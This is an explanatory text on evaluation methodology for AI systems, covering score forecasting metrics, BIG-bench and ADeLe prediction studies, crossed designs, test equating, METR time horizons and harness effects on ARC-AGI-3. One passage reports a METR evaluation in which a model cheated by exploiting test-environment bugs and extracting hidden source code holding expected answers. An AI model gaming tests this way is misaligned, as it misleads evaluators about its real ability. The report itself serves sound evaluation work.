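Evaluators can check whether a fall in score between stages was predictable even if they can't explain it. They record a forecast based on the earlier stages, then measure how far the later result differs from it. This tests how well the evaluation predicts results on new tasks.

A forecast can be a single number, such as System A's score on the unseen stage, or a probability of success for each task. Single numbers are easier to produce, but a test with three later stages yields only three forecast errors, too few to distinguish forecasting skill from luck. Probabilities for individual tasks also show whether the evaluators can predict which tasks the system will fail.

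### Measuring the error

For scores spread over many tasks or systems, the usual measure is explained variance. If y_i is an actual score, ŷ_i the forecast and ȳ the average of the actual scores, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1. Forecasting the average score every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative value. R² also depends on how widely the scores vary, so errors of five points lower it only slightly if the scores run from 0% to 100%, but a lot if they run from 60% to 70%.

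Two other measures suit tasks that a system either solves or fails. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a forecast ranks successes above failures. It is the chance that the forecast gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen solved task than to a randomly chosen failed one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match actual success rates. If a forecast is well calibrated, the system solves about 70% of the tasks with a forecast of 70%. The expected calibration error groups tasks by forecast probability and averages the gap between forecast and success rate across groups, weighted by group size.

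A forecast can have a low calibration error and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. System A solved 33 of the 100 tasks in its unseen stage. A forecast of 33% for every task would have had no calibration error, but an AUROC of only 0.5. A forecast of 90% for each task it solved and 80% for each task it failed would have had a perfect AUROC of 1, but would have implied about 83 repairs instead of 33. A manager could use the first forecast to decide how many programmers to keep on hand and the second to decide which faults to give them.

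### A simple baseline

A good result on any of these measures means little without a baseline. Strong systems tend to score high and scores on hard tasks tend to be low, so a forecast can look accurate even if it captures nothing about what a particular system can do. The baseline should therefore use only the system's average strength and the task's average difficulty. The part of a score that these two averages don't explain is the interaction. If System A is unusually bad at concurrency faults for an agent of its strength, that is an interaction, and a method that is supposed to identify specific abilities should predict at least some of it.

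The baseline is very hard to beat for System A, because the professionals' fall in log-odds already predicted its score on the unseen stage to within a point. A forecast of 35% based on a detailed profile of its abilities would have added nothing. This baseline requires somebody to have attempted the unseen tasks. If nobody has, the evaluators can only forecast that the system will repeat its same-family score of 66%, and almost any sensible method would beat that forecast. They should report which of the two baselines they used.

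### Filling in a table of BIG-bench results

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of prediction with graded levels of difficulty in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities*. They collected 56,143 records from BIG-bench, a large benchmark to which many researchers contributed tasks. The records cover 51 models in six families, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. A model family is one design in several sizes. Each record gives the model's family and size, one of 313 tasks, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the score. They trained several kinds of predictor on some of the records and tested them on the rest, splitting the records in five different ways.

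Their best predictor overall was a small neural network. Their baseline added an effect for each model to an effect for each task, with the number of examples treated as part of the task. The last column below, calculated from the two R² columns, gives the share of the baseline's squared error that the network removed.

| Records held out together | Network's R² | Baseline's R² | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
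| Single records, at random | 0.95 | 0.71 | 83% |
| One model on one task, with any number of examples | 0.93 | 0.71 | 75% |
| One model family on one task, in every size but with a fixed number of examples | 0.94 | 0.66 | 82% |
| One model family on one task, in every size and with any number of examples | 0.89 | 0.65 | 69% |
| A group of model families on a group of tasks | 0.86 | 0.62 | 63% |

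When the held-out records are chosen at random, the predictor can often work out a model's score with two examples from its scores with one and three. The later splits remove more of these similar records from the training data. For the last split, Ye and colleagues divided the model families and the tasks into three groups each, then held out all records of one family group on one task group.

Even the last split left the predictor plenty of information about the held-out model families and tasks. Suppose PaLM is in the held-out group of families and a subtraction task is in the held-out group of tasks. The predictor has no record of PaLM on subtraction, but it has PaLM's results on the other two groups of tasks and other families' results on subtraction. It is filling in a missing corner of a table of families and tasks. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that every family and every task appears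 somewhere in the training records. The predictor could not have handled a completely new task, because its input identifies each task by a label and doesn't describe what the task involves.

The 86% figure therefore applies when a developer runs a new model on part of an established benchmark and uses older models' results to help predict the rest. It does not show how well results can be predicted on a stage that no system has attempted.

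The network's advantage was also much smaller for ranking. For each task, Ye and colleagues compared the predicted and actual order of the results using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In the last split, the network averaged 0.42 and the baseline 0.37. Ignoring ties, the network put about 71% of pairs in the right order and the baseline 69%, and results varied by more than that difference from one group to another. The network predicted the size of the scores much better than the baseline, but it was hardly any better for choosing which model or setting to use on a given task.

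Testing only on random records would also have hidden a difference between two prediction methods. Gradient-boosted trees matched the network on those records, with an R² of 0.95, but in the last of the stricter splits their R² fell to 0.77, compared with the network's 0.86.

Ye and colleagues also looked for small sets of tasks that best predict results on the rest. The 24 tasks in BIG-bench Hard, a popular subset that its creators chose for difficulty, predicted those results no better than 16 tasks chosen at random, or than the best of 5,000 candidate sets of eight tasks. In one case, predictions based on BIG-bench Hard wrongly favoured a small model called BIG-G over GPT-3 Large. On the full benchmark, GPT-3 Large won on 30% of the tasks and BIG-G on 14%, with the rest tied. Sets that sampled many different kinds of task predicted well. BIG-bench Hard was never meant for prediction, but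 the result suggests that evaluators who want a development set to predict later stages should choose varied tasks and not simply hard ones.

### Predicting from a task's demands

To predict results on a task that no system has attempted, evaluators need to describe it in terms that also apply to older tasks. Burden and colleagues introduced an early method, measurement layouts, in *Inferring capabilities from task performance with Bayesian triangulation* (2023). Experts specify how a task's features determine the abilities it requires, such as navigation and vision, and a statistical procedure then infers an agent's level of each ability from its successes and failures. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that such approaches are hard to scale up, because experts have to build the model and annotate the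 test items.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, ADeLe, uses a language model for the annotation. They released the preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026. The figures below come from the preprint.

A language model first rates each question on 18 scales, using written rubrics that people can also apply. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume (how much work it involves). Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

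Evaluators then run a system on 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each scale, they plot the system's success rate against the level of demand. At each level, they count only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level, so that those demands don't distort the curve. The system's ability on the scale is the level at which it solves half the questions.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a system whose four ability levels are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because the question demands two levels more of the second ability than the system has.

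Turning this into a probability requires further assumptions. Suppose that a system with ability a has a 1/(1 + e^(−1.5(a − d))) probability of meeting a demand d, that demands of 0 can be ignored, and that the system must meet all the other demands, with independent chances of meeting each. It then has a 4.7% chance of meeting the second demand and a 98.9% chance of meeting the third, so it has about a 5% chance of solving the question. If a rewrite lowers the second demand from 4 to 2, the chance of solving it rises to 49%. It doesn't rise further because ADeLe defines ability so that a system whose ability equals a demand has a 50% chance of meeting it.

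For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict the model's chance of success on a question from that question's 19 ratings. The forest does not use the model's ability profile, so its accuracy shows that the question ratings are informative but tests the profiles only indirectly.

They compared the forest with two predictors that use the question's text. One is another random forest, which takes a numerical summary of the words (an embedding) as input. The other is an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models counting for more.

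| Questions in the test | Measure | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| From new tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

A model's average accuracy alone would give an AUROC of 0.5, because every question would get the same forecast. On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did, though training with the ratings took four seconds per language model instead of 300 hours. The ratings ranked questions better on new tasks, and their advantage grew on new benchmarks, where the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something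 that carries over between benchmarks.

These results are weaker evidence about completely unfamiliar work. The battery includes three benchmarks on reasoning about time, for example, so a "new" benchmark may closely resemble benchmarks in the training data. An AUROC of 0.75 also means that the forecast ranks the failure above the success in a quarter of all pairs of one success and one failure. The calibration errors are small, but if they pool results from several benchmarks, forecasts too high for one benchmark can cancel out forecasts too low for another. Evaluators who want to forecast the score on a particular stage need to know the error for each benchmark.

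None of the three predictors uses the share of other models that solved each question. Where those results exist, that share would be the natural measure of difficulty and a harder baseline to beat than average accuracy. No such results would exist for a task that nobody has attempted, which is where demand ratings should be most useful.

### Models stronger than those used for fitting

Evaluators will often want to predict the results of the next model, which is likely to be stronger than any they have results for. Ye and colleagues tested this by removing one large model at a time from their network's training records. The network's R² was 0.70 on the results of the largest GPT-3 model. On those of the largest PaLM model it was 0.15, even though the network had trained on every task and on PaLM's smaller versions. R² was much higher, at 0.93, when the network used results with fewer than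 three worked examples to predict results with three.

The PaLM experiment also shows that a small leak of test results can make a predictor look much more accurate than it is. Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment using a tenth of the large model's results to choose the network's settings, without training on them, and R² rose from 0.15 to 0.57. Training on that tenth raised it to 0.68. The predictor, like the system, therefore needs to be frozen before the later stages.

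In Zhou and colleagues' results, the AUROC of the demand ratings fell most on new benchmarks for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, it fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. That is almost the same as the fine-tuned LLaMA's 0.70, although the demand ratings remained much better calibrated. Zhou and colleagues point to a shortage of very hard questions. Because o1 solved 84% of the battery, it left few failures from which to learn its limits. Stronger models would fail even fewer questions unless someone adds harder ones.

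*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis made public in February 2026, tested prediction for stronger models on a much larger scale. It uses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. The thesis proposes a structured capabilities model, in which a language model's size influences a few underlying capabilities, and these capabilities determine its scores, apart from errors specific to each task. An earlier method, observational scaling laws, also condenses the scores into a few numbers but doesn't allow for such errors. The baseline uses only the model's size.

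Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models on the left-out task to estimate how that task depends on the capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. Each prediction therefore drew on about 3,500 known results for the same task, all from models that did worse on it than the models being predicted. The errors below are mean squared errors on a rescaled log-odds scale that allows for guessing, so they are not in percentage points.

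| Method | Error on the weaker 80% | Error on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Model size only | 1.70 | 3.56 |
| Observational scaling laws | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities model | 0.86 | 1.16 |

All three methods did worse on the stronger models, and the baseline's error more than doubled. The structured model did best on average, but its lead over observational scaling laws could easily be due to chance. It had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and Kearns reports a p-value of 0.64. That test assumes the two sets of errors are independent, although they come from the same tasks. Comparing the methods task by task suits the design better and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One task, Temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of the difference between the two averages.

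The decline was also uneven across tasks, which the averages don't show. On 13 of the 19 tasks, the structured model's error was smaller for the top fifth than for the rest. On a few others it was much larger, rising from 1.7 to 5.9 on Temporal sequences and from 0.5 to 4.8 on Web of lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth. Kearns finds that Temporal sequences depends mainly on a capability that appears only in the largest models. Weaker models mostly fail such a task, and their failures probably contain little information about how quickly scores will rise once models begin to succeed. Evaluators should be especially careful when forecasting results on a stage where every system so far has scored close to zero.

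### What a successful prediction shows about abilities

Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents the method as a way to predict performance on new tasks and link it to a model's specific strengths and weaknesses. The results support the claim about prediction much better than the claim about strengths and weaknesses. Demand ratings were useful for predicting which questions a language model would answer correctly, across 20 benchmarks and for models up to about the strength of o1. Few of the questions involve acting over many steps, so the results provide little evidence about an agent such as System A.

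Zhou and colleagues report that six of their scales predict almost as well as the full set. Different lists of abilities can therefore lead to nearly the same forecasts, so accurate forecasts don't show which list is right. Some of the accuracy also comes from atypicality, volume and guessability, which Zhou and colleagues include because these factors affect how hard a question is without changing the abilities involved.

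Kearns's results show how much the list of abilities can depend on technical choices. A standard factor model, fitted to the raw scores, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The structured model produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for the size of the AI models, which the structured model takes into account. But a third version, which ignored size and differed from the standard model only in using the rescaled scores, produced almost the same three factors. Most of the change therefore seems to have come from the choice of scale. All these versions fit the data acceptably by the usual standards, so a good fit cannot be used to tell whether the AI models have one main ability or three.

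Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal, while Kearns says that purely observational data cannot support causal claims. Kearns's position is safer. Suppose long complaints from users usually accompany concurrency faults, which System A cannot repair. A predictor that uses only complaint length would rank System A's successes above its failures quite well, but shortening the complaints would not help System A repair anything.

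Evaluators can test a causal explanation with matched tasks, such as faults that System A attempts both with and without a failing test. If its profile attributes failures to a weakness in identifying relevant information, supplying the test should help most on faults that require more of this ability than System A has, and very little on the others. If the test helped equally on all the faults, that would be evidence against the explanation, even if the forecasts had been accurate.

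## Separating a change of system from a change of tasks

Developers often release a new model before evaluators have finished writing new tasks, so the system and the tasks change at the same time. Suppose the company that uses System A replaces only the agent's model with a newer one and calls the result System B. System A scored 66% on the same-family stage last year, and System B scores 45% on the unseen stage this year. From these two scores, evaluators can't tell whether System B is a stronger system that faced harder tasks or a weaker one that faced tasks of similar difficulty.

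### The crossed design

A crossed design runs every system on every set of tasks. Here it needs two more runs: System B on the same-family stage and System A on the unseen stage. These are bridging runs, because each uses the system from one original result and the tasks from the other.

| | Same-family stage | Unseen stage | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 66% | 33% | 1.37 |
| System B | 85% | 45% | 1.94 |
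| System B's lead in log-odds | 1.07 | 0.51 | |

Write p_st for the success rate of system s on stage t. Then

log-odds(p_st) = a_s − d_t + g_st

where a_s is the system's strength, d_t is the stage's difficulty and g_st is the interaction, which neither of them explains. Adding the same number to every strength and every difficulty changes no prediction, so only the differences between them mean anything. The interaction also needs a convention. The simplest is to set it to zero everywhere except for System B on the unseen stage.

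The original comparison, 66% against 45%, is a fall of 0.86 in log-odds:

−0.86 = gain in strength − rise in difficulty + interaction

This is one equation with three unknowns. Running System B on the same-family stage gives the gain in strength, 1.07, because both systems then face the same tasks. System B's fall of 1.94 could still be any mixture of harder tasks and interaction. Running System A on the unseen stage instead gives the rise in difficulty, 1.37, because the system stays the same, but System B's lead of 0.51 on that stage could still be any mixture of strength and interaction. Calculating the interaction, which is −0.56, requires both runs.

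If there were no interaction, System B's log-odds would also fall by 1.37, and it would score about 59% on the unseen stage. It scores 45%, which is 14 points lower. The size of this shortfall depends on the scale. In percentage points, System B scores 19 points higher than System A on the same-family stage. Adding 19 points to System A's 33% on the unseen stage gives a prediction of 52% for System B, so the shortfall is 7 points.

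Four scores also can't show which system is unusual, because an interaction of −0.56 is equally consistent with System B being unusually bad at concurrency faults and System A being unusually good at them. Testing a third system would help. If its log-odds fall by about 1.4 between the stages, System B is more likely to be the exception, and if they fall by about 1.9, System A is.

### How many tasks it takes

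A shortfall of 14 points looks large, but the interaction combines four uncertain scores. With n tasks in each cell of the table, its standard error is

√[Σ 1/(n·p(1 − p))]

where the sum runs over the four success rates. With 100 tasks per cell this is 0.46, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.46 to 0.33 and includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size at the usual 5% level, the evaluators would need about 515 tasks in each cell.

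That calculation treats the cells as independent, as if each system had attempted different tasks. If both systems attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard task tends to lower both scores, and its effect largely cancels when evaluators compare them. If the two systems' results have a correlation of 0.5 across the tasks in a stage, the number of tasks needed falls to about 265 per stage. With 100 tasks per stage, the standard error falls to 0.33 and the interval runs from −1.20 to 0.08, which still includes zero.

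To get this benefit, evaluators have to keep each system's result on every task, since the totals don't show which tasks both systems failed. Running each system several times on each task also helps, because luck in single runs weakens the correlation. When a whole family of tasks is hard for both systems, that difficulty cancels out of the comparison, as it does for a single task. A stage still needs many families, because difficulty that affects only one system doesn't cancel.

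A real interaction may have nothing to do with the systems' skills. If 20 of the 100 unseen tasks have checks that are impossible to pass, removing them changes the interaction from −0.56 to −0.47. If System B's newer model trained on faults like those in the same-family stage, its 85% is too high, and the unseen stage seems to remove a lead that System B never really had.

### METR's change of task suite

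METR changed its tasks and its software at the same time, but published enough runs to separate much of one change's effect from the other's. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also moved its runs from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the statistical method as unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model was the same.

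METR also ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks in the new software, which gave a horizon of 4 hours 30 minutes. At face value, the software lowered the horizon by 7% and the new tasks then raised it by 19%. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the new estimate runs from under 3 hours to over 12 hours.

For OpenAI's o3, METR filled in all four cells.

| o3's time horizon | Old tasks | New tasks |
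|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The horizon rose by 27% from the old setup to the new one. If the tasks are changed first, the new tasks raise it by 23% and the new software then raises it by a further 3%. If the software is changed first, the horizon falls by 17%, and the new tasks then raise it by 53%. The split depends on the order because of an interaction: the software change made a difference on the old tasks and almost none on the new ones. Some of this interaction may be noise, though paired comparisons on the old tasks found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher in Vivaria, the old software. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

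The new tasks also affected models unevenly. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. If the new suite had been consistently harder or consistently easier than the old one across task lengths, the estimates should all have moved in the same direction. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

This made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Both trends use mostly the same models, so a reader who compared last year's published trend with this year's could mistake a change of tasks for faster progress.

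METR re-ran only 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the harness. Others had been too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend much.

### Equating with shared tasks or shared systems

When evaluators can't re-run an old system, they can try test equating, which puts scores from different tests on one scale. Exam boards use it when this year's paper has different questions from last year's. It requires anchors, which are things the two tests have in common. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) lists two usual kinds, common items and common examinees. Bridging runs use common examinees. These are rare in human testing, where few people can sit every question, but a language model can answer a whole benchmark.

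If the old system is no longer available, evaluators can use the tasks shared by the old and new suites to estimate how it would have scored on the new tasks. Suppose a new suite keeps 40 old tasks. The retired system solved 24 of them (60%) and a new system solves 30 (75%), so the odds of success have doubled from 1.5 to 3. On the tasks added to the suite, the new system scores 50%, which is odds of 1. If the same ratio holds on those tasks, the retired system's odds would be 0.5, or a score of about 33%.

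The anchors limit how accurate the estimate can be. With 40 shared tasks and independent results, the 95% interval for the retired system's score runs from about 16% to 57%, even if the new system's score of 50% is exact.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) applies equating to the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The benchmarks changed between the leaderboard's first and second versions, so equal average scores on the two versions do not indicate the same ability. Because tasks from BIG-bench appear in both versions, the paper proposes linking the two scales by holding the estimated difficulty of those tasks constant.

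Shared tasks, or anchors, are poorly suited to the unseen stage of a staged test, which needs tasks that nobody has used. Anchors are old by definition, so the newer model is more likely to have been trained on them. If it has, its lead on the anchors will be too large, and equating will make the retired system look weaker than it was and progress look faster than it was. Keeping the anchors private reduces this risk, as does keeping a few open-weight models, whose files anyone can store, and running them on every new set of tasks.

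### Epoch's joint scale

Equating can also link many tests at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. The work comes from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their model is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a success rate. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. Apart from the slope, this is the crossed design without an interaction.

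The data contain 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of other results connects them. If half of the models had been tested only on one half of the benchmarks, and the rest only on the other half, no chain would connect the two groups, and adding 1 to every capability and difficulty in one group would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They also fixed the slope and difficulty of one benchmark, because otherwise the whole scale could shift or stretch without changing any prediction.

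Slopes matter for System B because a difference in slope can look like an interaction. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the current version of the scale, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the scale is expected to go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI's slope is more than twice as steep. If the slope of System A's unseen stage were just under half that of the same-family stage, a gain of 1.07 on the same-family stage would correspond to a gain of about 0.51 on the unseen stage. System B would then have no special weakness. These explanations can't be distinguished with only two systems. With many systems, a difference in slope would produce a regular pattern across all of them, while a special weakness would make System B depart from the pattern.

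Interactions the formula leaves out show up as prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula still explained 81% of the variance on average, though the models' overall strength could account for most of that.

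The scale has other limits as a bridge. Scores that Epoch collected from outside sources often come from different harnesses, so a model can appear more capable only because its harness was better. The scale probably overestimates the difficulty of very new benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a model's value can shift slightly when other models get new results, even if its own data have not changed. Evaluators who quote a value from the scale should therefore record the date of the fit.

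### When the same score means different abilities

Equating relies on measurement invariance, meaning that the same score reflects the same ability in every system. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives the psychologist Meredith's definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is a test result, ξ is the ability, y is a particular level of that ability, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of results. Once the ability is known, the group should give no further information about the result. The paper treats this as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, such as people and language models. One weaker form, metric invariance, requires each item to depend on the ability equally strongly in both groups but allows the item to be harder for one of them.

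Invariance can fail for single items. Suppose ten of the repair tasks show the error message only in a screenshot, and System B can read images but System A cannot. These tasks measure System B's repair skill, but System A may fail them because it cannot see the error message. Psychologists call it differential item functioning when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of success on the same item. If ten other tasks favour System A by as much, the two biases cancel out in the total scores on the old tasks, but a new stage with many screenshots and few of those other tasks will favour System B.

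Finding such items is hard. The classical test compares groups of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) calls matching on ability ill-defined in its own setting, where the groups are language versions of a benchmark and the language changes how well models do overall. For System A and System B, the problem is partly circular, because evaluators need a fair score to match the systems on ability, but to get that score they need to know which items are unfair.

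*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) addresses the circularity by repeating the estimate. The procedure first estimates the models' abilities from all the items, measures how differently each item behaves for different model families, and then re-estimates abilities from the items that behave most alike across families. It does this three times. It also weights the selected items to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty levels. If three items stand in for twelve of the same kind, for example, each counts four times. Models from half of the developers determine the selection and weights, which are then frozen and applied to models from the other half. This guards against choosing items that suit only the models used to select them. The procedure cannot help much if most of the items are unfair in the same direction, because the remaining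 items would then be judged against the unfair ones.

Scoring rules can break invariance too. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

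| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The three rules give the same estimate for a model that never cheats, but for GPT-5.6 Sol the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The choice of rule can therefore completely change a comparison with an older model, even though both models attempted identical tasks.

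Each rule has its own bias. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success treats finding an answer key as the skill being tested. Leaving attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. Closing the loopholes and rerunning both systems on the repaired tasks would give better evidence than any scoring rule.

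### A harness that grows in stages

Sometimes the model stays the same while the rest of the system (the harness) grows. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 17 sequences of three to six stages each, built from 802 existing tasks. At every stage the harness gains tools, written procedures (skills) or specialist agents, and keeps the earlier ones. Each task enters at the first stage where everything it needs is available, so it needs at least one of the new additions. The researchers rerun each task at every later stage.

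With three stages, the results form a triangle.

| | Tasks from stage 1 | Tasks from stage 2 | Tasks from stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness 1 | Run | | |
| Harness 2 | Bridging run | Run | |
| Harness 3 | Bridging run | Bridging run | Run |

Comparing cells within a column shows the effect of the harness, because the tasks stay the same. Comparing cells within a row shows how much the groups of tasks differ for one harness. Cells on the diagonal differ in both harness and tasks, as in the original comparison between System A and System B. The empty cells are combinations where the harness lacks the tools the tasks require. Harnesses 2 and 3 can both run the tasks from the first two stages, so those four cells allow an estimate of the interaction, which is how much the effect of the harness depends on the group of tasks.

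Ke and colleagues summarise the columns as backward transfer, the average change from each task group's first score to its score at the last stage, weighted by the number of tasks in the group. If a group of 50 tasks falls from 40% to 34% and a group of 25 rises from 20% to 24%, backward transfer is (50 × −6 + 25 × 4)/75, or −2.7 points. Gains and losses can partly cancel in a single figure, so the full triangle is worth publishing.

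Performance on old tasks fell in some sequences, although the model was unchanged and everything the tasks needed was still available. The worst average fall was 5.3% when tools were added, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents. The paper's opening figure lists larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, so the sizes are unclear. The 34.7% must be a relative change, because the same agent solved under 10% of the tasks with a growing pool of specialists. A third of so few successes is a small number of tasks, so the result is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

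Growth also helped on one of the two task collections, where agents with the full set of tools solved 30.2% of the tasks, compared with 26.0% when they had only the tools each task required. With the full set, they processed nearly three times as much text. This gain doesn't contradict the losses on old tasks, because it is measured against a hand-picked set of tools, not the harness of an earlier stage.

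### Fixed elicitation or elicitation redone for each system

System B runs in System A's harness, with prompts that the evaluators tuned for System A's model. Only the model differs between the two systems, but the prompts may suit System B's model badly. Evaluators could instead elicit each system separately, which may show its ability better but changes more than the model.

Adding more tasks will not remove the problem. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that standard models of testing treat errors as random noise, an assumption that AI systems systematically violate. They describe an AI model's result on a question as the sum of its true level, separate shifts from the wording, the settings and the surrounding context, and random error. Adding questions averages out only the random error. If a setting lowers one model's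 score by ten points on every question, the average over a thousand questions will still be ten points too low.

The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 show how large such shifts can be. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark's official harness, which is deliberately plain, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see brief notes on past moves, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting part of it. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output text.

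ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, in both kinds of harness on the semi-private games. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which keeps the reasoning and uses compaction. Each score is the model's best in that harness, and the two scores came from different levels of reasoning effort.

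| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one in the Provider Adapter. Part of that difference is a ceiling effect, because the Provider Adapter score was already about 98%. Even so, nobody can say how much this model gains from more reasoning, or from the better harness, without holding the other fixed.

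The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra's lead was 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large. Comparing the models with their provider's features would require running Sol on the same hidden games in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's result on the public games suggests that Sol would score much higher there, but the public games are easier, so that result doesn't show how much higher.

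ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what a fair comparison requires. ARC Prize wants to compare models through the same minimal interface, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products, because they match how people use the models. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores these settings produce, but its argument has some merit. When a harness deletes a model's earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses more performance than one trained to write everything down, so a shared interface can still favour some models. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them.

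Redoing the elicitation for each system has its own bias, because the effort may differ between systems. A developer's engineers know their model better than an outside evaluator does. Evaluators can reduce this bias by keeping the elicitation procedure the same instead of the harness. They give each system the same development set, number of hours and computing budget, then freeze the resulting harness before running the later stages.

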